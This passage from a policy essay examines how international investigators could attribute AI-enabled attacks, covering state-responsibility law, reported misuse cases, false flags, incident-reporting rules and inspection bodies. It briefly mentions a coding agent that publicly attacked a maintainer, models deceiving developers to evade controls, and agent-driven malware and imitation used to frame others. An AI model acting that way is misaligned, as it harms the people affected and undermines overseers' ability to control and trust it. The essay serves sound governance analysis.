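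"State-sponsored" also has no fixed legal meaning. It could describe Ministry of State Security officers, whose acts are attributable to China under Article 4. It could describe contractors, in which case investigators would need proof under Article 8 that China instructed or controlled them. It could also describe hackers whom the government funds but does not direct, and the *Nicaragua* judges would probably have found that funding insufficient for attribution. Anthropic's published evidence does not show which of these applies. Because the purpose was espionage, China might not have broken international law even if the whole accusation is true.

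The hackers' main tool in this case was an American company's model, so a literal answer to "which state's system acted" would be the wrong country. Investigators have to establish who was controlling the system, which they can't do just by identifying the model.

### More accusations in 2026

Anthropic made several new attributions in September 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). They vary a good deal in strength:

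| Operation | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Evidence of a link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against Ukrainian and other European targets | A group that included a Russian speaker | Methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, and public reporting linked the group to Midnight Blizzard |
| Intrusion attempts against about 50 organisations | Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, two of them undergraduates | Some of the material they gathered matched state intelligence priorities |
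| Pro-Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking coordinator in Bangui | An outside research group confirmed identities, and Anthropic tied the coordinator to a network under Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| About 70 fake news websites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | None found |

Western governments regard Midnight Blizzard as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic said only that its attribution was "consistent with" reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) called the campaign "suspected Russia-linked" in its text but left "suspected" out of the headline. Microsoft had also seen the same method of theft and described it in July.

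The Changsha case would be the hardest for a lawyer to attribute to a state. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was looking for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group spied on foreign governments' networks, which suggests a state customer, but did most of its hands-on hacking against victims inside China, which suggests otherwise. They might have been contractors, or ambitious students building a portfolio. Attribution under Article 8 depends on which they were, and knowing their names would not settle that.

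Anthropic was right to be cautious about who was behind the fake news sites. It suspected that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it could not confirm who had paid and found no evidence that any government had directed the work. Firms that sell influence to anyone who pays make it easier for their customers to deny involvement.

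Governments have also made accusations that suit AI companies. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of training their own models on American models' answers on a huge scale. The agencies said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). AP (2026) reported that Beijing rejected the claims. Awareness is much less than instruction or control, so even if the agencies are right, the copying would not count as China's own act. China's awareness could matter for due diligence, but only if copying a model's abilities violates another state's rights, which is doubtful.

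Google, Anthropic and xAI had already made similar accusations, as Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional committee in April. These companies compete with the ones they accuse, own the systems that recorded the alleged copying, and decide which records to release. The accusations may still be true, but no international investigator can yet ask an AI company for all of its logs, as police can ask a bank for all of its camera footage after a robbery.

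### Planted clues

An attacker can also plant evidence against someone else, which is called a false flag. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware disrupted the organisers' computers, and parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that a hidden record of the tools used to build the malware did not match the rest of its code, and that someone had copied the record from North Korean malware. In the NotPetya indictment, American prosecutors blamed the Olympic attack on the same GRU unit.

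Shared infrastructure can mislead investigators too. In 2019, British and American agencies reported that the Russian group Turla had taken over an Iranian group's hacking tools and servers and used them for its own spying. A victim who traced an intrusion to those servers might well have blamed Iran.

*An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) presents a system for weighing evidence that an enemy may have planted. It separates observations, such as that someone built the malware on a computer set to English, from the conclusions analysts draw from them, such as that someone built it in an English-speaking country. Analysts can give an observation a probability, and a competing argument may defeat a conclusion. The system also shows which evidence a verdict depends on, so an analyst who discovers a planted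 clue can see which conclusions relied on it. Anthropic's evidence would benefit from the same treatment, because the conclusion that the hackers worked for the Chinese state is several steps away from the observation that they stopped work on a holiday.

AI makes several familiar clues less useful:

- **Skill.** Investigators used to suspect a state when an attack needed many experts. Anthropic now says that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because individuals with agents can run campaigns that once took teams.
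- **Code.** The suspected Russian spies had agents that rewrote their malware whenever security products detected it. Code that keeps changing is harder to match with earlier attacks.
- **Accounts.** Criminals steal the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI, so the activity appears to belong to the keys' owner. One hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys.
- **Language and habits.** Security firms publish detailed accounts of how well-known groups work. An agent could read them and then copy a group's vocabulary, favourite tools and working hours.

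Using AI can also expose the attacker. Propagandists and hackers plan their work with a model, so its developer may see drafts, target lists and standing instructions that no victim would find. The Changsha students revealed enough for Anthropic to learn about their studies and job interviews. But a group that runs its own model avoids this risk, and a careful intelligence service has good reason to run one.

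### When clues add up

Using several clues protects against false flags, as the usual reply goes, but only if the clues are of different kinds. Suppose that before looking at the evidence, investigators of the hospital attack think there is a 10% chance that State C was behind it, a 2% chance that someone was imitating State C, and an 88% chance that it was an unrelated group. They then find four independent clues: the language, the working hours, the tools and the choice of targets. Each is three times as likely if State C did it as if an unrelated group did, so together they are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as likely. But a good imitator would leave the same clues as State C, so they don't help investigators tell the two apart.

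Multiplying each starting chance by the weight of the evidence gives 810 for State C (10 × 81), 162 for the imitator (2 × 81) and 88 for the unrelated group. The probability that State C was responsible is then:

810 ÷ (810 + 162 + 88) ≈ 76%

More clues of the same kind will rule out the unrelated group but cannot distinguish State C from its imitator, so the probability that it was State C cannot rise above 10 ÷ 12, or about 83%.

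Now suppose they find a record of a payment from State C's intelligence service to the firm. Such a record is hard to fake, so suppose it is 20 times as likely if State C was responsible as under either of the other explanations. The figure for State C rises to 16,200 and the probability that it was responsible rises to about 98%, which is higher than any number of easily copied clues could have raised it.

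For the hospitals, such evidence might include bank records, intercepted calls, a former employee's testimony, or messages on a phone the police had seized. The evidence is more convincing when the people who hold it have different interests, as in the criminal case over MH17. Similarly, Anthropic's finding about the radio station in Bangui is easier to believe than its finding about GTG-1002, because an outside research group had identified the people involved in the Bangui case.

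If five allied governments blame State C after reading the same intelligence report, their accusations amount to one piece of evidence. The allies may have good reasons to hide the source, who might be a clerk in State C's intelligence service and could be killed if exposed. But an investigator who can't ask how the clerk knew, or whether the clerk had a grudge, should give the report less weight than a bank transfer that anyone can inspect. People who propose an independent cyber attribution body hope that states would let a few trusted investigators ask such questions.

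Even strong evidence may not show who ordered an attack, which is what governments want to know. A payment from State C's intelligence service shows that the firm worked for it, but the payment might have been for something else. If investigators also had an invoice or message naming the four hospitals, they could find that the firm had acted on State C's instructions. Otherwise, they could report the payment and the firm's attack as facts and say that they had not established who ordered the attack.

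## How would investigators learn of an AI incident and reach the evidence?

A message naming the four hospitals would help determine State C's part in the attack, but investigators would have to find it before somebody deleted it. The hospitals would know within minutes that their systems had failed, but might take weeks to suspect an AI agent. The company in State A might notice a strange account the same night without knowing that anyone had died. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". Developers are usually best placed to see a danger early but have the least incentive to report it, which is a good argument for requiring them to.

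### Who has to report what

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps to run a power grid or sort job applicants, to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it happened. They may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. A company may not alter the system in a way that could affect an inquiry into the causes until it has told the authorities, much as aviation rules protect wreckage. But EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

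The agent in the hospital case would probably run on a general-purpose model, which the Act treats separately. Developers of the most capable of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

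| Rule | What companies must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | National authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model's weights | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
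| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If the firm in State B deliberately sent the agent into the hospitals and several people died, the attack might not fit any of these.

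The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of the incident or, under the EU code, of its model's involvement. A developer that never learns its model was involved in the hospital attack therefore never has to report it. The evidence may be deleted in the meantime. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept business customers' requests for up to 30 days, and kept none for some customers. If the hospitals took 20 days to suspect an agent and the developer then used its full 15 days to report, logs of the attack kept for 30 days would already be gone.

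None of these rules requires a company to tell a foreign government about an incident. California's public records law exempts the incident reports the state receives, though officials may pass them to the federal government. A country outside the EU whose hospitals had failed might first learn about the model from news reports.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to communicate about AI incidents but have not said publicly what they will share. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that on 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two governments notify each other of incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Six days later both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews'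 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI", although the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence".

The American announcement does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A week later, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The two presidents had apparently agreed to a channel before anyone had designed it. Bessent said the talks had covered agents that nobody controls and people outside government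 using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He did not mention attacks by a government, which would be the hardest to report.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). Each country would apparently report on its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

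After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent also said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would help investigators much more if it required each military to record who made each decision and what that person saw. Public accounts of the Minab strike lack these records.

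A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from the US Defense Secretary. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states agreed within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, is a better model for what a warning should contain. It requires governments to report details including the time, the exact location and the likely cause. An AI equivalent might require them to report the model and its version, the time of the first known harm, the accounts involved, and the traces other countries should look for. But even a complete warning between Washington and Beijing would not reach the four countries with the hospitals unless someone passed it on.

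### Deciding which incidents matter

Whoever receives these reports has to decide which ones need an international response. The scheme that Gomez and colleagues tested has eight criteria, drawn from AI law, public health, finance and aviation, which an official would apply in this order:

1. Was AI a cause, and with what confidence?
2. Does an existing rule exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
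3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
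7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident can end in escalation, which means international coordination, or in an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. Otherwise the official discards it. The ten test cases came out as follows:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage using Claude Code | Escalate |
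| Sexualised images of people, made with Grok without their consent | Escalate |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
| Fake news campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites planting disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| An exposed database of 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for agents | Alert |
| A coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
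| An alleged ricin plot in India | Discard |
| The Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The military case failed at the second step because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Gomez and colleagues took that exclusion from existing law. The strike on the school in Minab would presumably have been excluded at the same step, regardless of how many children died.

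Officials would discard the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but investigators often have to establish that themselves. A better rule might be to preserve evidence in grave cases where the cause is unknown, and decide later whether to escalate them.

### Four faults in the triggers

The most serious fault that Gomez and colleagues found in current law is that most reporting triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see someone steal its model's weights or get the model's help with a weapon, but the harm comes later, where the developer can't see it. The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, require a government to report even a single case of smallpox. Only one trigger in SB 53, the one for deceptive models, applies without confirmed harm. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights partly closes this gap, but only for companies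 that have signed the code.

The laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. An AI agent that disrupted 40 small clinics over a month, with minor harm at each, might never cross a threshold. EU rules address this problem for banks by requiring them to add together computer failures that have the same root cause.

Other thresholds are hard to use. A developer would struggle to tell from its data whether someone had infringed an EU law protecting fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion are clear but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but falls far short of either figure.

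Finally, some harms are continuous. The researchers cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of a mental health crisis. If such signs always triggered an escalation, the alerts would never stop. They propose watching for an abnormal rise instead, as banks do with fraud losses. This is sensible, but it would need shared definitions and steady data from several competing companies, and neither exists yet.

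The test covered only ten incidents, and the researchers were judging criteria they had designed. Their account of the Grok images and the chatbot harm is also hard to follow, because they escalated both on severity but say that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Other assessors might reasonably have stopped at an alert.

Better triggers for developers would still miss some incidents. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian fake news campaigns, and the researchers think that even complete data from every developer would not have revealed the pattern. An international investigator would therefore need to accept reports from victims, security companies and former employees, as well as governments.

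### The inspection nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW must give the state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention, but only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so. The state must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and in the meantime they can watch what leaves it.

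No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the United States has publicly accused several members, including Russia and Iran, of breaking it. A request is a formal accusation, and the accused state may respond with a request of its own. The accuser may also have to reveal secret intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone moved the evidence, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence. Each year without a request probably makes the first one look more extreme.

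The IAEA has a similar power and has hardly used it. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it can seek a special inspection if it lacks the information it needs to do its job. It carried one out in Romania in 1992, at the government's request. In February 1993 it demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea, which refused and announced the next month that it was leaving the NPT. The agency did not demand a special inspection in Syria after 2008, although it suspected the country had built a secret reactor.

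States that have accepted the IAEA's additional agreement also allow shorter visits, known as complementary access, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors make more than a hundred of these visits in a typical year, so a visit doesn't suggest guilt.

An AI agreement should copy the routine inspections. If every incident that met a fixed threshold automatically led to a request for records, no government would have to make an accusation first. Because most requests would go to innocent companies, guilty ones would find it harder to claim they had been singled out.

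### How to show something without showing everything

Managed access is the compromise that made challenge inspections acceptable to states with secrets. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, or limit inspectors to a few buildings that they pick at random. It may also restrict chemical tests to checking whether particular banned chemicals are present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

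Two of these rules would have to change for AI. A state may log off its computers during a challenge inspection, which makes sense at a paint factory but could hide nearly all the evidence in an AI investigation. Twelve hours is little time to clean a chemical plant, but it is more than enough to delete a log or move a model to another country. Watching the gates would not help, because files can be sent over a network.

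| Evidence | What managed access might look like | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Inspectors test the model on a machine in the developer's building and take no copy | The developer loads a different version |
| Logs | Inspectors see one account's activity for the hours around the attack | The developer chooses which entries to show, or has already deleted some |
| Staff | Inspectors ask about the account and past safety tests, but not about future products | A company lawyer or government official in the room intimidates the witness |
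| Data centres | Inspectors examine particular servers while covers hide other customers' machines | The operator has moved the work elsewhere |

Witnesses may be afraid to talk to investigators. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists in private, but many refused to speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder present. An AI engineer might feel safer talking after leaving the company, but a confidentiality agreement could prevent it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it can't protect a worker in another country.

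### Save first, argue later

The simplest option is an order to preserve records, which investigators can send before anyone has decided who may read the records. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has roughly 80 members, one government can already ask another to have stored data preserved for at least 60 days and formally request the data later. Preservation requests go through contact points that are available day and night. But a government may refuse if it thinks the request would harm its sovereignty or security, as State C surely would. China and Russia are not members, but in October 2025 both signed a newer UN convention with similar provisions.

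A copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and others showed that such orders can work for AI logs, but also that they can be too broad. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. For the hospitals, investigators could ask for one account's activity over a few weeks, which would be much easier to defend.

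A preservation order depends on the company's honesty, so investigators might want a sealed copy of the evidence that the company doesn't control. The company could encrypt the copy and split the key among five organisations in different countries, so that any three of them would be needed to open it. The evidence would still be recoverable if two of them lost their parts of the key. This works well for logs, but copying a model's weights is riskier. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single ordinary drive, and any copy outside the company would be an obvious target for thieves. It seems better to leave the weights where they are and deposit only their hash elsewhere.

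Inspectors could then examine the model on the developer's premises. Britain tried something similar with the Chinese company Huawei, whose equipment ran in British telephone networks. From 2010, a centre in Banbury examined Huawei's code. Huawei employed the staff, but they held British security clearances, and from 2014 a board led by a British intelligence official oversaw their work. The staff found serious flaws despite working for Huawei, but for years they could not confirm that the code they examined was the same code that ran in the networks. AI inspectors would face that problem too unless they had a hash of the model from before the incident.

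Investigators may need only answers to specific questions about a company's logs. A neutral laboratory could search the logs and report, for example, whether any customer's agent had sent a command to delete files to the four hospitals between 2 and 3 a.m. The limited chemical tests under managed access work the same way. Similarly, the American government searches data from the international payments network SWIFT for links to terrorism, and independent overseers can block a search that breaks the rules. The main risks are that the answers to many narrow questions can together reveal what the company wanted to hide, and that a search of incomplete records will wrongly find nothing.

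Investigators could also let the party under investigation collect the evidence while they watch. In 2015 Iranian technicians took samples at Parchin, a military site, under IAEA monitoring, an arrangement critics thought absurd. The samples still contained two particles of what appeared to be processed uranium, too few to determine where they had come from. This approach can be better than nothing when inspectors can see each step, but watching a computer search a database is much harder than watching someone wipe a surface.

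### What a refusal can show

If a state refuses all of these, investigators can draw a conclusion from the refusal. Judges at the World Trade Organization have held that they may do this when a government withholds information, and the IAEA's Article 19 has a similar effect. The IIT chose not to draw a conclusion from Syria's refusal to cooperate.

How much a refusal shows depends on what was on offer. Suppose investigators think there is a 30% chance that State C ordered the attack, and they ask for unrestricted access to its intelligence service's computers. A guilty state would refuse 90% of the time, but an innocent one might refuse 60% of the time, since its computers hold many other secrets. After a refusal, the probability of guilt rises only to about 39%:

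(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

Now suppose investigators ask a neutral laboratory to search only for payments to one firm. An innocent state has much less reason to refuse, so perhaps it would do so 10% of the time, while a guilty one would refuse 80% of the time:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

The figures are invented, but they show why investigators should offer generous protection for secrets before drawing any conclusion from a refusal. Even 77% would be a poor basis for sanctions without other evidence. Investigators should also treat lost records differently from withheld ones. American federal courts let a jury assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. Investigators should not suspect a company because its logs expired on schedule before anyone told it about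 the attack, but they should seek an explanation from one that deleted its logs the day after a preservation order.

### Whose secrets?

Trade secrets are probably the easiest to protect. Most questions about the hospital attack concern one customer's account, and investigators can answer many of them from logs and invoices without examining the model's weights. A company that says its whole business is at risk should have to explain which records would reveal which secrets. Developers still have reason to worry when inspectors come from a country with rival AI companies, so they might be allowed to reject particular inspectors, as states can under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not all of them.

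Privacy is harder to protect because the people affected are not there to defend it. The agent's saved context might contain the medical records it stole, so copying it would spread those records further. Investigators could replace patients' names with codes before anyone analysed the records, and return or destroy the originals when the case closed. But a neutral party should hold the list that matches names to codes, since a court may later need to identify the patients who died.

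Military secrets are the hardest evidence to reach, and no option here would work against a determined refusal. A target database or an intelligence service's instructions can reveal sources, plans and weaknesses that have nothing to do with the incident, but secrecy can also hide a crime. Under managed access, a state must at least specify what it wants to hide. A government might let cleared inspectors from a country it trusts read one officer's screen log and confirm publicly that it matched the official account. If the government refused even that, investigators would have to rely on evidence outside its control and report exactly which records it withheld.

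## What kind of international body could investigate an AI incident?

Investigators can report which records a government withheld only if some body hires them, gives them the case and lets them publish. No international body does this for AI. This table compares six that could. The no-blame board is modeled on aviation investigations, the majority-vote team on the OPCW's work in Syria, and the breach-finding agency on the IAEA. A state or company can hamper any of the six by withholding records, so the "blocking" column lists only who can stop an inquiry from starting or finishing.

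| Design | Who can start an inquiry | Who can block it | Who supplies evidence | Who states the conclusion | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-blame board | The state where the harm happened | That same state, by never finishing | The states, developer and operator involved | The board's investigators | Safety recommendations |
| Majority-vote attribution team | Member states, by voting to create it | Enough members voting against it or its budget | Victims, willing governments and companies | The team | A vote on censure or penalties |
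| Breach-finding agency | Its inspectors | A state that never joins, or a board that will not vote | The inspected state, under a treaty | The board of governments | A demand to correct the breach, then perhaps a referral |
| Experts on the Secretary-General's list | Any UN member, by request | The Secretary-General, or the country the team must enter | That country, witnesses and laboratories | The experts | A report to every UN member |
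| Joint US–China commission | Either government or both, depending on its terms | Either government | The two governments and their companies | Both governments together | Whatever both accept, perhaps in secret |
| Independent researchers | The researchers, or a victim who asks them | Nobody officially, though donors can stop paying | Victims, public data and willing companies | The researchers | A public report with no official force |

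### Experts on call

In 1987 the UN General Assembly gave the Secretary-General a standing power to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) now handles nearly all the chemical cases. The Secretary-General's power, known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism, is the only international means of investigating alleged biological attacks, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*.

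The mechanism has no permanent inspectors. Governments nominate people and laboratories to a list, which in July 2026 held 649 experts for field missions, 139 advisers and 102 laboratories, as UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026) reports. Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024), in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, describe how an inquiry should run:

1. A UN member gives the Secretary-General evidence that an attack may have happened.
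2. The Secretary-General decides within 24 hours whether to investigate, and may refuse only on a few grounds, such as weak evidence or danger to the team.
3. A team leaves within 48 hours of that decision, after agreeing access with the country concerned.
4. The team interviews witnesses and takes samples. Two laboratories analyse them, and a third can help if the two disagree.
5. The Secretary-General sends the results to all UN members.

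The Security Council has no formal role in the mechanism, so no state can veto an inquiry. But the team needs the consent of the country it wants to enter. In the early 1980s the accused governments would not cooperate with inquiries into alleged attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, and the experts reached no firm conclusion. Iran asked for an inquiry, and the experts confirmed repeated chemical attacks there between 1984 and 1988. In 2013 the team took five months to set off for Syria, but then confirmed the use of chemical weapons in four of seven cases. Nobody has yet used the mechanism for a suspected biological attack.

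It is less clear whether such a team could name the attacker. Jakob and colleagues think the mandate at least implicitly allows attribution, but that in practice it would depend on the request and the politics of the case.

Much also depends on the Secretary-General. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent experts to Iran even though the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed it at first. However, the permanent members of the Security Council can veto candidates for the job, and in 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali. A Secretary-General who hopes for reappointment may hesitate to investigate a permanent member.

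Russia has tried to give the veto a more direct role. In 2020 it proposed that states deal with alleged biological attacks only under the Biological Weapons Convention, which sends such complaints to the Security Council. The draft failed by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. Iran voted for the draft as a whole but against the paragraph on the Security Council, because it feared Western dominance there. China later co-sponsored a narrower draft, the UN General Assembly's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2022), which left out the Security Council's role and focused on revising the procedures. That draft also failed.

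The mechanism could investigate an AI incident today only if someone had used AI to help make a chemical or biological weapon and then used the weapon. For anything else, the General Assembly would have to create a similar list of AI specialists. The rule about laboratories would be worth copying. Suppose each laboratory has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether the agent in the hospital attack ran on State A's model. Two laboratories will agree on the right answer 81% of the time and on the wrong answer 1% of the time. In the other 18% of cases they disagree, and a third laboratory settles the matter:

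0.81 + (0.18 × 0.9) ≈ 97%

This works only if the laboratories make different mistakes, which they would not if all three ran the same fingerprint test.

Keeping the experts on a list trained is harder than compiling the list. UNODA's basic course in July 2026 trained 16 experts and was the seventh since 2022. If the other six were about the same size, the seven courses have trained roughly 110 of the 649 experts on the list. AI specialists would need retraining more often than microbiologists because AI systems change so quickly.

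The Secretary-General can also order an inquiry without a special mechanism. In 2019 António Guterres set up a board to examine attacks on hospitals and other protected sites in north-west Syria. It found it "highly probable" that "the Government of Syria and/or its allies" had carried out several of the attacks, but it did not name Russia. This would be the quickest route for the four hospitals, though the findings might be just as guarded.

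None of these arrangements suits a disaster that nobody can explain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has proposed a team to investigate disease outbreaks of unknown origin. The team would start work on weaker evidence than the Secretary-General's Mechanism requires. A similar team for AI incidents would help hospitals whose systems had failed, even if nobody yet suspected an AI agent.

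### An archive for future courts

The General Assembly found another way around the veto in December 2016. The Security Council could not agree to refer war crimes in Syria to the International Criminal Court, so the Assembly created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) to prepare cases for whichever courts might later hear them. Resolution 71/248 passed by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it (Human Rights Watch, 2016) but had no power to block it.

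The United Nations resolution requires the IIIM to collect, preserve and analyse evidence and to prepare files for criminal proceedings, but the IIIM does not prosecute anyone itself. United Nations University's *Accountability Mechanisms or Bodies* quotes the Secretary-General as saying that it has a "quasi-prosecutorial function". Russia argued in 2017 that the General Assembly had exceeded its powers by creating the IIIM, and Just Security's *Russia Maintains Objection to General Assembly's Mechanism for Syria* confirms that this was the first time the Assembly had created such a body.

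The IIIM could do little about Assad while he held power, but national prosecutors made good use of it. By December 2025 it had supported 256 investigations and received more than 530 requests for help, according to its head (Petit, 2025, *Statement by Mr. Robert Petit*).

A similar archive would suit AI incidents, because evidence disappears quickly and a court may not hear the case for years. But the Assembly created the IIIM more than five and a half years after the crimes began. Soil, bodies and witnesses can still provide evidence after that long, whereas a company may delete its logs within a month. An AI archive would therefore have to exist before the incident, and its staff would have to be able to request records on the first day.

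### Attribution without governments

People who work on cybersecurity have been designing an independent body to attribute attacks for more than a decade. In 2014 a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested an international council to attribute attacks and settle disputes about them. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an organisation that would investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence. Later that year researchers at RAND, another American think tank, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium in more detail. Its members would be experts from universities and technology companies, with no government representatives, and they would investigate attacks at a victim's request and publish their findings for others to check.

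Nobody has created any of these bodies. Governments that are good at attribution presumably see little reason to share intelligence with outsiders who may contradict them, and other governments may doubt a body that depends on American technology companies for data. Excluding governments makes RAND's proposed consortium look more neutral, but it also removes the people who could intercept a call or seize a server.

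A small team of researchers can also investigate on its own. In 2009 a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto uncovered a spying network with infected computers in 103 countries, after the Dalai Lama's office let them examine its machines. Most of the control servers were in China, but the team did not conclude that the Chinese government was responsible. The four hospitals could invite a similar team within hours. It would probably do well at finding out what the agent did but, like the 2009 team, stop short of blaming a state.

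### What people have proposed for AI

Early proposals for an international AI body were mostly about preventing harm. In May 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the IAEA that could inspect the most powerful AI projects. Later that year, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country's own regulator would deal with its developers, so foreign inspectors would see fewer secrets. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries advanced chips.

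International penalties normally need a joint decision, which a few states can prevent. This scheme cleverly reverses that by having each member write the penalty into its own law, perhaps as a condition of its own certificate, so that states would have to act together to avoid imposing it. But the organization would judge how well a country regulated its companies, not who had attacked a hospital. It would also cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define to exclude systems built under direct state authority for the military or intelligence services. State A might lose its certificate over the hospital attack while State C kept its own.

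The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on 9 November 2026, deals with incidents more directly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states and nine companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

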